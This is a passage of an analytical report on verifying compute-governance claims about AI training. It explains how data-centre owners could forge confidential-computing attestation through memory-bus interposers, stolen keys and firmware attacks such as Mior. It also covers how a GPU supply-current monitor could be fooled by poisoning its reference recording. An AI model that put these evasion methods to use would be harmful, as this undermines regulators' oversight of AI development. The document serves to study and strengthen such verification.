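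Monfared and colleagues propose tests that need no trusted hardware. In one, a challenger sends the GPU a new problem, such as multiplying large matrices, and times the answer. A GPU busy with undeclared work should answer late. In another, the GPU has to process data that should be in its own fast memory. Fetching the data from elsewhere would take measurably longer.

An interposer on the host's memory wouldn't undermine these tests, because they don't rely on the host's attestation. But the researchers describe the results as heuristic indicators rather than proof. A fast answer suggests that a suitable GPU was free at that moment, but doesn't show which GPU answered or what it did later. Frequent testing also uses power and computing time.

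An owner who controls only the memory bus should therefore be unable to defeat on-chip metering, if chipmakers build it and keep the counter and key inside the chip. The same owner can defeat metering that depends on host software.

### Licences that the chip enforces

An operating licence is a signed message that allows a chip to do a set amount of work. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip stores the issuer's public key and checks the signature itself. Each licence names one chip, so the owner can't use it on another. Each licence also has a number, and the chip rejects old numbers so the owner can't use a licence twice. When the chip's meter reaches the limit, the chip slows down or stops.

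Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that spreads thousands of small checking circuits across the chip, each controlling some logic that the chip needs to work. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

Of the five proposals, this one depends least on the host, since the key, the meter and the check can all stay inside the accelerator. The licence number works like the counters that client SGX used to detect old data restored to memory. But if a careless design kept the latest number in unprotected memory outside the chip, an owner could restore an earlier number and reuse an old licence.

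The regulator could also make the scheme depend on the host again by issuing licences only to servers that attest to running approved software. An owner who forged the attestation would then receive genuine licences. These would still limit how much work the chips did, but not what kind.

Harack and colleagues suggest that frequent renewals could also help detect tampering. The chip would have to answer a cryptographic challenge at each renewal, and a late answer could lead to an inspection. But AI chips often break down, so a missing answer is weak evidence of cheating. The method also fails if the owner has copied the chip's key. The published attacks on host memory don't let an owner do this with NVIDIA's GPUs.

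Licences would still face attacks on the accelerator itself. Ansari lists disturbing its voltage, probing it for secrets and editing its circuits. These attacks generally need more skill or equipment than fitting an interposer, but a state might have both. Ansari rates this kind of off-switch as needing more research, so nobody can yet say how well it would resist such attacks. A memory-bus device alone shouldn't defeat a licence that the chip enforces entirely by itself, but it could defeat any rule about how the owner uses the licensed work.

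### What 1% of a data centre could do

Gloria Z uses an example to show how little room for error a treaty might have. A data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, and its owner secretly uses 1% of them for something else. The time they need to perform C operations is

time = C / (hidden share × number of GPUs × operations per second)

The treaty that MIRI has drafted has a "strict threshold" of 10^24 operations. For that amount,

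time = 10^24 / (0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds

which is about 116 days. (The essay rounds it to 100.) With eight GPUs in each host, the 100 hidden GPUs fit in 13 of the data centre's 1,250 hosts.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares. It also includes 10^25 operations, the amount of training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

| Hidden share | GPUs | Hosts | Days to reach 10^24 | Days to reach 10^25 |
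|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 2 | 1,157 | 11,574 |
| 1% | 100 | 13 | 116 | 1,157 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 125 | 12 | 116 |

These times assume that every GPU runs continuously at its full rate. At 40% of that rate, the 116 days become 289. The number of servers an owner would have to lie about still depends on the threshold. Reaching 10^25 operations in four months takes 125 hosts at the full rate, which would be much harder to hide than 13.

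Memory-bus attacks are cheap at this scale. The materials for 13 DDRop devices would cost about $2,000. With TEE.fail, the owner could move a single device from host to host and extract 13 keys. The owner could then report that all 1,250 hosts were running approved inference while 13 of them trained a model.

Ansari describes a RAND licensing scheme that cuts a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. At that limit, 10,000 chips would still perform 10^17 operations per second, the same rate as in the example. An owner whose licences had all expired could in principle still reach 10^24 operations in 116 days. A scheme meant to restrain large owners would need a much lower limit.

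### Registering machines and revoking them

A register of approved machines would make forgery harder, and *TEE Anchor* describes how to build one. An organisation reads each CPU's identifier from evidence signed by the manufacturer, then signs a certificate for that identifier. A verifier accepts an attestation only if the identifier in it matches the one in the certificate. In tests, this added about five milliseconds to verifying a TDX quote.

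In this design, the organisation that manages the machines signs the certificates, because the aim is to reassure its customers. Intel offers a similar tool, Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a machine's owner signs. In a governance scheme, the verifier would have to sign instead, because otherwise the company under inspection would be vouching for itself.

With such a register, an owner could no longer use a PCK taken from a second-hand server, because the regulator would not recognise the server's identifier. In the example, the owner would have to extract a key from each of the 13 hosts, which would take about ten hours at the speed WireTap reports. This is an improvement over one stolen key that works everywhere, but an owner with 116 days could easily do it.

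The register can't detect an owner who attacks registered machines, because the identifiers would still match. *TEE Anchor* places this case out of scope and makes the organisation responsible for its own physical security. That is reasonable for a bank that wants to show customers its servers are in a guarded building, but it doesn't help a regulator inspecting the bank.

The scheme also lets the organisation revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. A regulator could then stop accepting a machine's evidence as soon as it discovered a false report, though discovering one would remain the difficult part. The regulator could instead revoke every type of processor from which researchers have forged attestations or taken attestation keys, but this would exclude both of the Intel families that NVIDIA supports as hosts, along with AMD's Milan.

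### Machines that nobody declared

A company could avoid attestation by leaving machines off the register. Gloria Z distinguishes the accuracy of a company's declarations from their completeness, and attestation can contribute directly only to accuracy. If the company keeps 13 servers in a building that the regulator doesn't know about, it doesn't have to forge any evidence, because nobody will ask those servers for it.

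Declared machines can also do undeclared work. Attesting one job doesn't account for the rest of the day, so a complete scheme has to cover every chip at every hour. An owner who diverted each of the 1,250 hosts for 1 per cent of the day, or 14.4 minutes, would gain about as much computing as from 13 hidden hosts. Training a model this way would be awkward, because the work would have to stop and start across the whole data centre, but it requires no attack on memory.

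Harack and colleagues explain that it is hard to show that no forbidden computation is taking place, because a company has to rule out every place where it could happen. Attestation from known servers couldn't do that even if their memory buses were perfectly secure. Finding undeclared machines requires chip registries, trade records and outside sensors.

Buying GPUs secretly and faking attestation are alternative ways to cheat, so better control of one makes the other more attractive. A company that can easily buy GPUs without a regulator's knowledge has little reason to fit interposers. If governments tracked every advanced chip, the company would have to misuse chips that the regulator already knew about, and memory-bus attacks that let it falsify attestation would become much more valuable.

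### Starting with the TEEs that exist

Gloria Z argues that regulators should build on commercial TEEs because they are already in production. Customers pay for privacy, so companies already have reasons to make these systems secure and open to inspection. Regulators could then add checks to existing products without asking companies to sacrifice profit for something new. Harack and colleagues also think governance could start quickly this way, since leading AI chips already support confidential computing and new on-chip mechanisms would take years to design and deploy.

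O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious, calling research into tamper-proofing "essential" if TEEs are to withstand people with unsupervised physical access. The later Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks all supported their concern. Ansari's hardware taxonomy allows for both positions. It classes remote attestation built on commercial TEEs as a near-term option, and a version able to resist a state with physical access as needing more research.

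Gloria Z accepts that memory-bus attacks would be "low-hanging fruit" under an international treaty, but ranks hardware auditability as the bigger problem. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA generate or certify the keys that attestation depends on. Anyone with access to that process could sign a valid report about any software without having the chip. Allen and colleagues give the example of a spy agency working with a manufacturer to add a fake TEE to a network. This wouldn't necessarily let the agency decrypt data in a TEE that was already running, but other participants might never detect the fake.

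Harack and colleagues report that there is no known way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. A state that took one chip apart to examine it could therefore still not be sure about the others.

Whether memory-bus attacks or the manufacturer's keys are the bigger problem depends on who is checking whom. A national regulator inspecting a company can usually assume that Intel isn't forging certificates on the company's behalf, so it should worry first about the cheap device on the memory bus. Rival states can't make that assumption, especially if the chipmaker is based in one of them, and better memory encryption wouldn't resolve their doubts about the manufacturer's keys. Gloria Z's ranking is therefore persuasive for a treaty but not for most domestic regulation.

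The essay is also too optimistic in calling the security problems "fixable", since servers already in data centres will keep their present memory encryption. Commercial TEEs are still a reasonable place to start, because they can catch honest mistakes and protect a cooperative company from outsiders. But where a company alone controls the hosts, a regulator should trust attestation from those hosts no more than the company's own word.

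## Which defences would restore trust

Memory encryption with freshness would require new chips. For servers already in use, a verifier can instead try to establish who is able to open them, because every attack on the memory bus starts with someone handling the memory modules. Attestation reports contain no evidence of who has that access.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, illustrates the gap using Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential VMs. Anyone can run that firmware on a TDX server in a basement, and the resulting quote looks the same as one from a Google data centre.

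### Approved CPUs and ownership tokens

The simplest custody evidence is a signed list of approved CPUs, like the register in *TEE Anchor*, and the verifier has to trust whoever compiles it. After WireTap and TEE.fail, many blockchain networks stopped letting machines join with only a valid attestation quote. According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response already had extra admission controls or added them.

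Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) makes such a list easier to maintain. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, an article from a company that runs Ethereum services on TDX, explains the procedure from Intel's technical report:

1. The cloud company records the permanent identifier of each processor it buys.
2. When a server first starts, it generates a second identifier for the whole platform. Intel signs a statement that links this identifier to the processors inside.
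3. The cloud company checks those processors against its inventory and signs a token stating that the platform belongs to it.
4. Each quote from the server includes the platform identifier, and the verifier looks for a token with the same one.

If the company sells the server, it performs a factory reset, which generates a new platform identifier. The old token no longer matches, so the buyer can't pass the machine off as part of the company's fleet. The company can also revoke the token.

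POE was not yet usable in the first half of 2026. Intel had published the specification but not the tools, according to the Ritual essay, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. Some cloud providers have their own versions. Microsoft signs a certificate chain showing that a confidential VM runs in Azure, and Google was reportedly working on a way to tie quotes to its machines.

Flashbots uses the term "Proof of Cloud" for any cryptographic proof that a workload runs on hardware in a known provider's facility. An alliance of companies has adopted the same name for a registry with three planned levels. At the first level, human witnesses confirm that a given provider controls a given machine. The second would add a check by a security chip, and the third would monitor machines continuously. Only the first was operating when the Ritual essay appeared, and the public could not yet search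 the registry. Witnessing CPUs one at a time is slow, but it means the provider isn't the only party vouching for the machine.

### Tying the VM to a security chip

An ownership token identifies the machine but not the hypervisor running on it. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which Rezabek and colleagues designed, identifies both. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on many motherboards that records hashes of the software a machine starts and signs them with its own key. The cloud company certifies the TPM in each of its servers.

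On a server that a customer rents whole, DCEA works in four steps:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature measures the hypervisor and other host software and records the results in the TPM.
2. The host creates a signing key that works only while those records match approved values.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the matching public key in its TDX quote.
4. The verifier sends a random number and receives both the quote and a statement signed with the key. It checks that the key matches the hash, that the two sets of measurements agree, and that the cloud company certified the TPM.

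Suppose an operator runs the VM on a server at home but presents a TPM statement from a rented server in a Google data centre. The VM's quote contains the hash of the home server's key, so it doesn't match the statement from Google's server. Rezabek and colleagues formally proved that DCEA detects this kind of substitution and built a prototype on Google Cloud. Wider use depends on cloud companies giving customers access to the TPM and supporting measured start-up, which not all of them do. AMD's SEV-SNP also lacks the registers that the design uses for later measurements.

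The proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures. An operator with a stolen PCK could forge a quote containing the hash of the rented server's key, and the two pieces of evidence might then match. To detect this, the verifier would need a record of which CPU and TPM share a server. DCEA therefore works best with POE or a list of CPUs. Rezabek and colleagues also recommend this combination, but for a different reason.

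| Scheme | Whom the verifier trusts about custody | What it adds to a quote | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved CPUs | Whoever compiles the list | The CPU is a known one | In use |
| POE | The owner who signs the token | The platform belongs to a named owner | Specification published, tools not yet released |
| Proof of Cloud alliance | Human witnesses | Someone has confirmed who controls the machine | First of three levels operating |
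| DCEA | The company that certifies the TPM | The VM and an approved hypervisor share a certified machine | Prototype |

### When the operator signs for itself

POE and DCEA are designed for a customer who trusts a cloud company but can't tell whether a given machine belongs to it. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the company won't tamper with its own hardware, because it would lose more by getting caught than it could gain. That assumption is reasonable for a company that rents servers to strangers.

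This defence fails when the suspect is an AI company with its own data centre, because the company would sign its own POE tokens and certify its own TPMs. It could truthfully state in a token that a server belongs to it and stands in its building, then fit an interposer to that server the same afternoon. The token would still be true, but a regulator would learn from it only that the company has the server.

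An AI developer that rents its servers is easier to check, because the cloud company could act as an outside witness. But some of the largest cloud companies, including Google, also train their own models or invest in the developers who rent from them. A rival state would also object that a government can compel a cloud company to cooperate in secret. According to the Ritual essay, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to reveal the demand.

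The signature therefore has to come from someone who would lose if the owner cheated. For domestic regulation this could be the regulator's inspector, and under a treaty it could be inspectors from the rival state. The verifier could require signatures from both sides, so that neither could approve a machine alone. POE's format should allow this, because a verifier can choose whose tokens to accept. However, no one has published a version for arms control.

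Even an honest inspector can vouch for a machine only on the day of the visit. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach's short paper *Mind the Gap* (not the Flashbots article of the same title) warns that a dishonest operator could move an endorsed machine to another site, where it would keep producing acceptable evidence until its token expired or someone updated the inventory. With 90-day tokens, an owner could also leave the server in place, open it on the second day, and have 88 days of valid endorsements left. Shorter tokens would require more frequent visits, unless something on the machine could show that nobody had opened it since the last visit.

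### Seals, inspections and repairs

A tamper-evident enclosure is a case or seal that nobody can open without leaving a mark. Rezabek and colleagues suggest combining such enclosures with intrusion records and attestation, so that a trusted authority could vouch for servers on a company's own premises. They compare this to Apple's programme for checking the hardware behind its private AI service. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that Apple's programme doesn't let outsiders verify the hardware independently, which a regulator would need to do.

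Whether an inspection or a seal would help depends on what each attack leaves behind.

| Attack | Inspection after the attack | Seal applied before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | The module looks normal, but its configuration data gives a false size | Shows that someone opened the case |
| Battering RAM and DDRop | The interposer is visible if it is still fitted | Shows that someone opened the case |
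| TEE.fail | Nothing to find once the owner removes the device | Shows that someone opened the case |
| Mior and the Milan seed extraction | No device on the memory modules | Little help, because neither attack needs access to the memory modules |

Inspections work best against DDRop, because its interposer has to stay in place while the false VM runs. The inspector doesn't need to open every server. If an owner has altered k hosts and the inspector opens a random fraction f of them all, the chance of missing every altered one is roughly

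(1 - f)^k

In the earlier example, an owner cheated on 13 of 1,250 hosts. Opening 100 hosts would give the inspector about a 66% chance of finding an interposer, and opening 260 would raise this to about 95%. The visits would have to be unannounced, because an owner with an hour's notice could shut down the 13 servers and remove the interposers, although 13 sudden shutdowns would look suspicious.

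TEE.fail is harder to catch because the owner keeps the stolen key after removing the device, and sealing the machine afterwards would not stop the owner from using that key. POE's factory reset could fix this by giving the platform a new identity, because endorsements of the old identity, including the one the stolen key belongs to, would no longer be accepted. An inspector could examine the memory modules, seal the case, have the server reset, and then sign a token for the new identity. Each step exists in some published design, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on an uncooperative owner.

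Frequent repairs would make the seals hard to maintain. TDX needs at least eight memory modules per host, so 1,250 hosts contain at least 10,000 modules, and some will fail. Each replacement would mean breaking a seal, and an owner who wanted access could falsely report a fault. The regulator would need inspectors on site or a rule that a repaired machine loses its endorsement until the next visit. Seals also work only if inspectors can spot forgeries, and a state could put far more effort into forging them than a company could.

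### Moving the guarantee to the accelerator

Sealing the whole server encloses many parts that often need repair. In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which would protect a smaller area. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor, which monitors how the accelerator is used and checks that use against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the hardware from tampering. The proposal calls for an open design that outsiders can audit and for rules that the parties can update.

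A companion report by Petrie and Aarne considers several ways to build it, from firmware changes to custom hardware. Their preferred "interlock" design gives the guarantee processor direct access to the data going in and out of the accelerator. The processor could then check the accelerator's work directly instead of relying on the host's reports.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above a certain size. Today an owner with DDRop could falsify the host's report of what the GPU is doing. With an interlock, the guarantee processor would monitor the data and commands that reached the accelerator and sign its findings with a key kept inside the enclosure. An interposer on the host's memory modules could not change those findings, and a stolen PCK would be useless because no Intel quote would be involved.

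Secrets such as a regulator's test questions would still have to be encrypted until they were inside the enclosure, as in the single-TEE designs described earlier.

FlexHEG would also make the enclosure the owner's target, and the enclosure would still be in the owner's building. One possible response is to avoid storing the key. The Ritual essay describes research on physical unclonable functions, which are circuits that regenerate a key from tiny variations in the silicon that probing tends to destroy. The project to build a signing chip this way is a four-year programme.

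The verifier would also have to trust the maker of the guarantee processor, although an open design would be easier to check than a proprietary CPU. The scheme would not cover accelerators without the module. Petrie and Aarne thought the technology could be ready by 2027, but owners would have to replace or refit their existing accelerators. FlexHEG would therefore address the memory-bus problem better than seals on servers, but it would take much longer to deploy.

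### Measuring the GPU's supply current

A verifier can also collect evidence that doesn't pass through the owner's computers. GPUs draw current in patterns that depend on their workload, and a sensor clamped around the power cable can record those patterns.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one NVIDIA H200. The operator declares the GPU's workload, and the verifier records the GPU's supply current while it runs. A model trained on recordings of the declared work flags anything that doesn't match. The model needs no examples of forbidden training, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how the operator might hide it.

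Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, running a language model, training one or doing non-AI work. The method divides the recording into five-second windows and scores each by how much it differs from the declared work. The threshold is set so that 5% of the windows in a separate recording of declared work exceed it. The monitor raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

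The study tested five ways to disguise training: alternating it with inference, running both at once, disturbing the timing of the training steps in either of two ways, and lowering the GPU's power limit. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, disguised or not. In a separate test, Kimpson hid short bursts of training within declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 complete episodes, the shortest lasting 5.1 seconds, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

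A current sensor monitors the GPU all day, including the 14.4 minutes a day when the owner in the earlier example diverts every host. If Kimpson's result holds for larger systems, the owner would have trouble hiding even a few seconds of training.

That condition is very uncertain. The experiment used a single GPU, whereas frontier training runs across thousands. The model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The declared work was idling and the two stages of running one model. A real company would run many models under changing loads, and the verifier would have to record every kind of work. Only the false-alarm rates and the continuous-monitoring results come from data that Kimpson had held back during development.

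Kimpson also didn't test an operator who studies the detector and then adjusts the disguise. The study omits a disguise called diluted low-rank adaptation, which hides a light form of fine-tuning. Kimpson reports that this disguise cut detection to 43% in an earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifier used readings from the chip itself.

False alarms could become a problem at scale. One alarm in 8.8 hours is very few for one GPU, but the same rate across 10,000 GPUs would be about 1,100 an hour. The true rate could be much lower or higher. Kimpson's test day included only about half an hour of declared inference. It produced no alarms, but that is statistically compatible with as many as six an hour on each GPU. An alarm also shows only that the work didn't match the declaration. Undeclared non-AI work set off the monitor almost all the time, so an inspector would have to find out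 what caused each alarm.

### Who controls the reference recording

The method's most serious weakness is the recording of declared work, which the verifier makes on the operator's own GPU. An operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can cause the monitor to accept training.

The threshold is especially easy to corrupt. Kimpson set it using 340 windows of declared work, so that 5% of them scored higher. Adding 18 windows of training makes them

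18 / (340 + 18) = 5.03%

of the total. The training windows have the highest scores, so they now fill the top 5%, and the threshold rises to their level. Detection of the hardest case, training that runs alongside inference with neither slowed down, fell to zero. The monitor gave no sign of trouble, because a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms. Those 18 windows amount to 90 seconds of training.

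Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording, spread it over several days, and later test the monitor with training it should catch. The test training has to resemble disguised training. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training after the 18 windows raised the threshold, so it would have passed a test that used only undisguised training.

Kimpson's approach also depends on custody, because it assumes that the verifier owns the sensor and that the operator can't touch it. An operator who could reach the cable might move the sensor or replay an old recording, much as DDRop makes a CPU read old data. The verifier would need to seal the sensor and the cable, though these are easier to enclose than a whole server and need less maintenance than its memory.

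Measurements of supply current also can't show most of what attestation is supposed to show. They might reveal that a GPU was training when its owner had declared inference, and they are useful as an independent check on that claim because the owner can't defeat them by attacking the host. Kimpson didn't test whether they could distinguish one model from another, and they can't confirm that a safety filter checked the requests or that an evaluation score is true.

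### If the memory bus were fixed

Even if Intel and AMD restored freshness to server memory and every interposer stopped working, an owner could still attack the host through software. Two attacks published in 2026 demonstrate this on AMD machines.

Mior diverts the Secure Processor's memory traffic during start-up. This leaves part of the Reverse Map Table uninitialised, although start-up appears to succeed. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers could then switch on debugging for a confidential VM and read or change its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious one, so that AMD's processor signed a false report.

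The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, along with a plug-in device such as a graphics card. An AI company has all of these. Better memory encryption wouldn't prevent the attack, because the Secure Processor never writes the missing entries to memory.

The researchers demonstrated Mior on one Zen 5 processor. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but didn't test them. Milan and Genoa, the AMD hosts that NVIDIA supports for GPU confidential computing, belong to those two generations, so Mior probably endangers today's GPU servers, but this is unproven.

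Unlike the memory-bus attacks, Mior has a fix. AMD lists updated security firmware dated 12 August and planned to send the full platform firmware to server makers in December 2026. As with the BadRAM update, the verifier has to require the update. If the fix comes with a new version number, AMD's versioned signing keys should let a verifier reject reports from unpatched machines.

This safeguard no longer works on Milan, because an owner who extracts the root seed, as in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, can sign for any version without installing the fix.

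AMD told the researchers in April 2026 that it saw no need for action because the attack starts with a flaw it had already disclosed. The attack does start there, but that is a poor reason not to act. The first flaw is in code built permanently into the processor, and an owner can always install the old firmware that exploits it. AMD's versioned keys were meant to protect anyone who checked the version from such firmware. The second flaw exposes the secret behind those keys, so the earlier disclosure no longer protects the verifier.

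Other software attacks continue to appear. XCA describes three attacks related to Mior, called Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus, that also misconfigure connections inside AMD's processors. Staleus doesn't apply to TDX, because Intel's design doesn't use a separate security processor as its root of trust. However, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software.

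Measured start-up, as in DCEA, would help against some of these attacks by showing the verifier which BIOS and hypervisor the host is running. The Mior demonstration required modifying the BIOS, and a trustworthy firmware record might have revealed the change. But DCEA doesn't yet support AMD, and the record would be useful only if someone other than the owner had certified the TPM and protected it from tampering.

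The sensible course is to stop relying on attestation from AMD's Milan processors when their owner might be the attacker. Seals on the memory modules wouldn't make a leaked seed secret again. A sensor that measures current in the GPU's power cable would still work, because it doesn't depend on AMD's keys.
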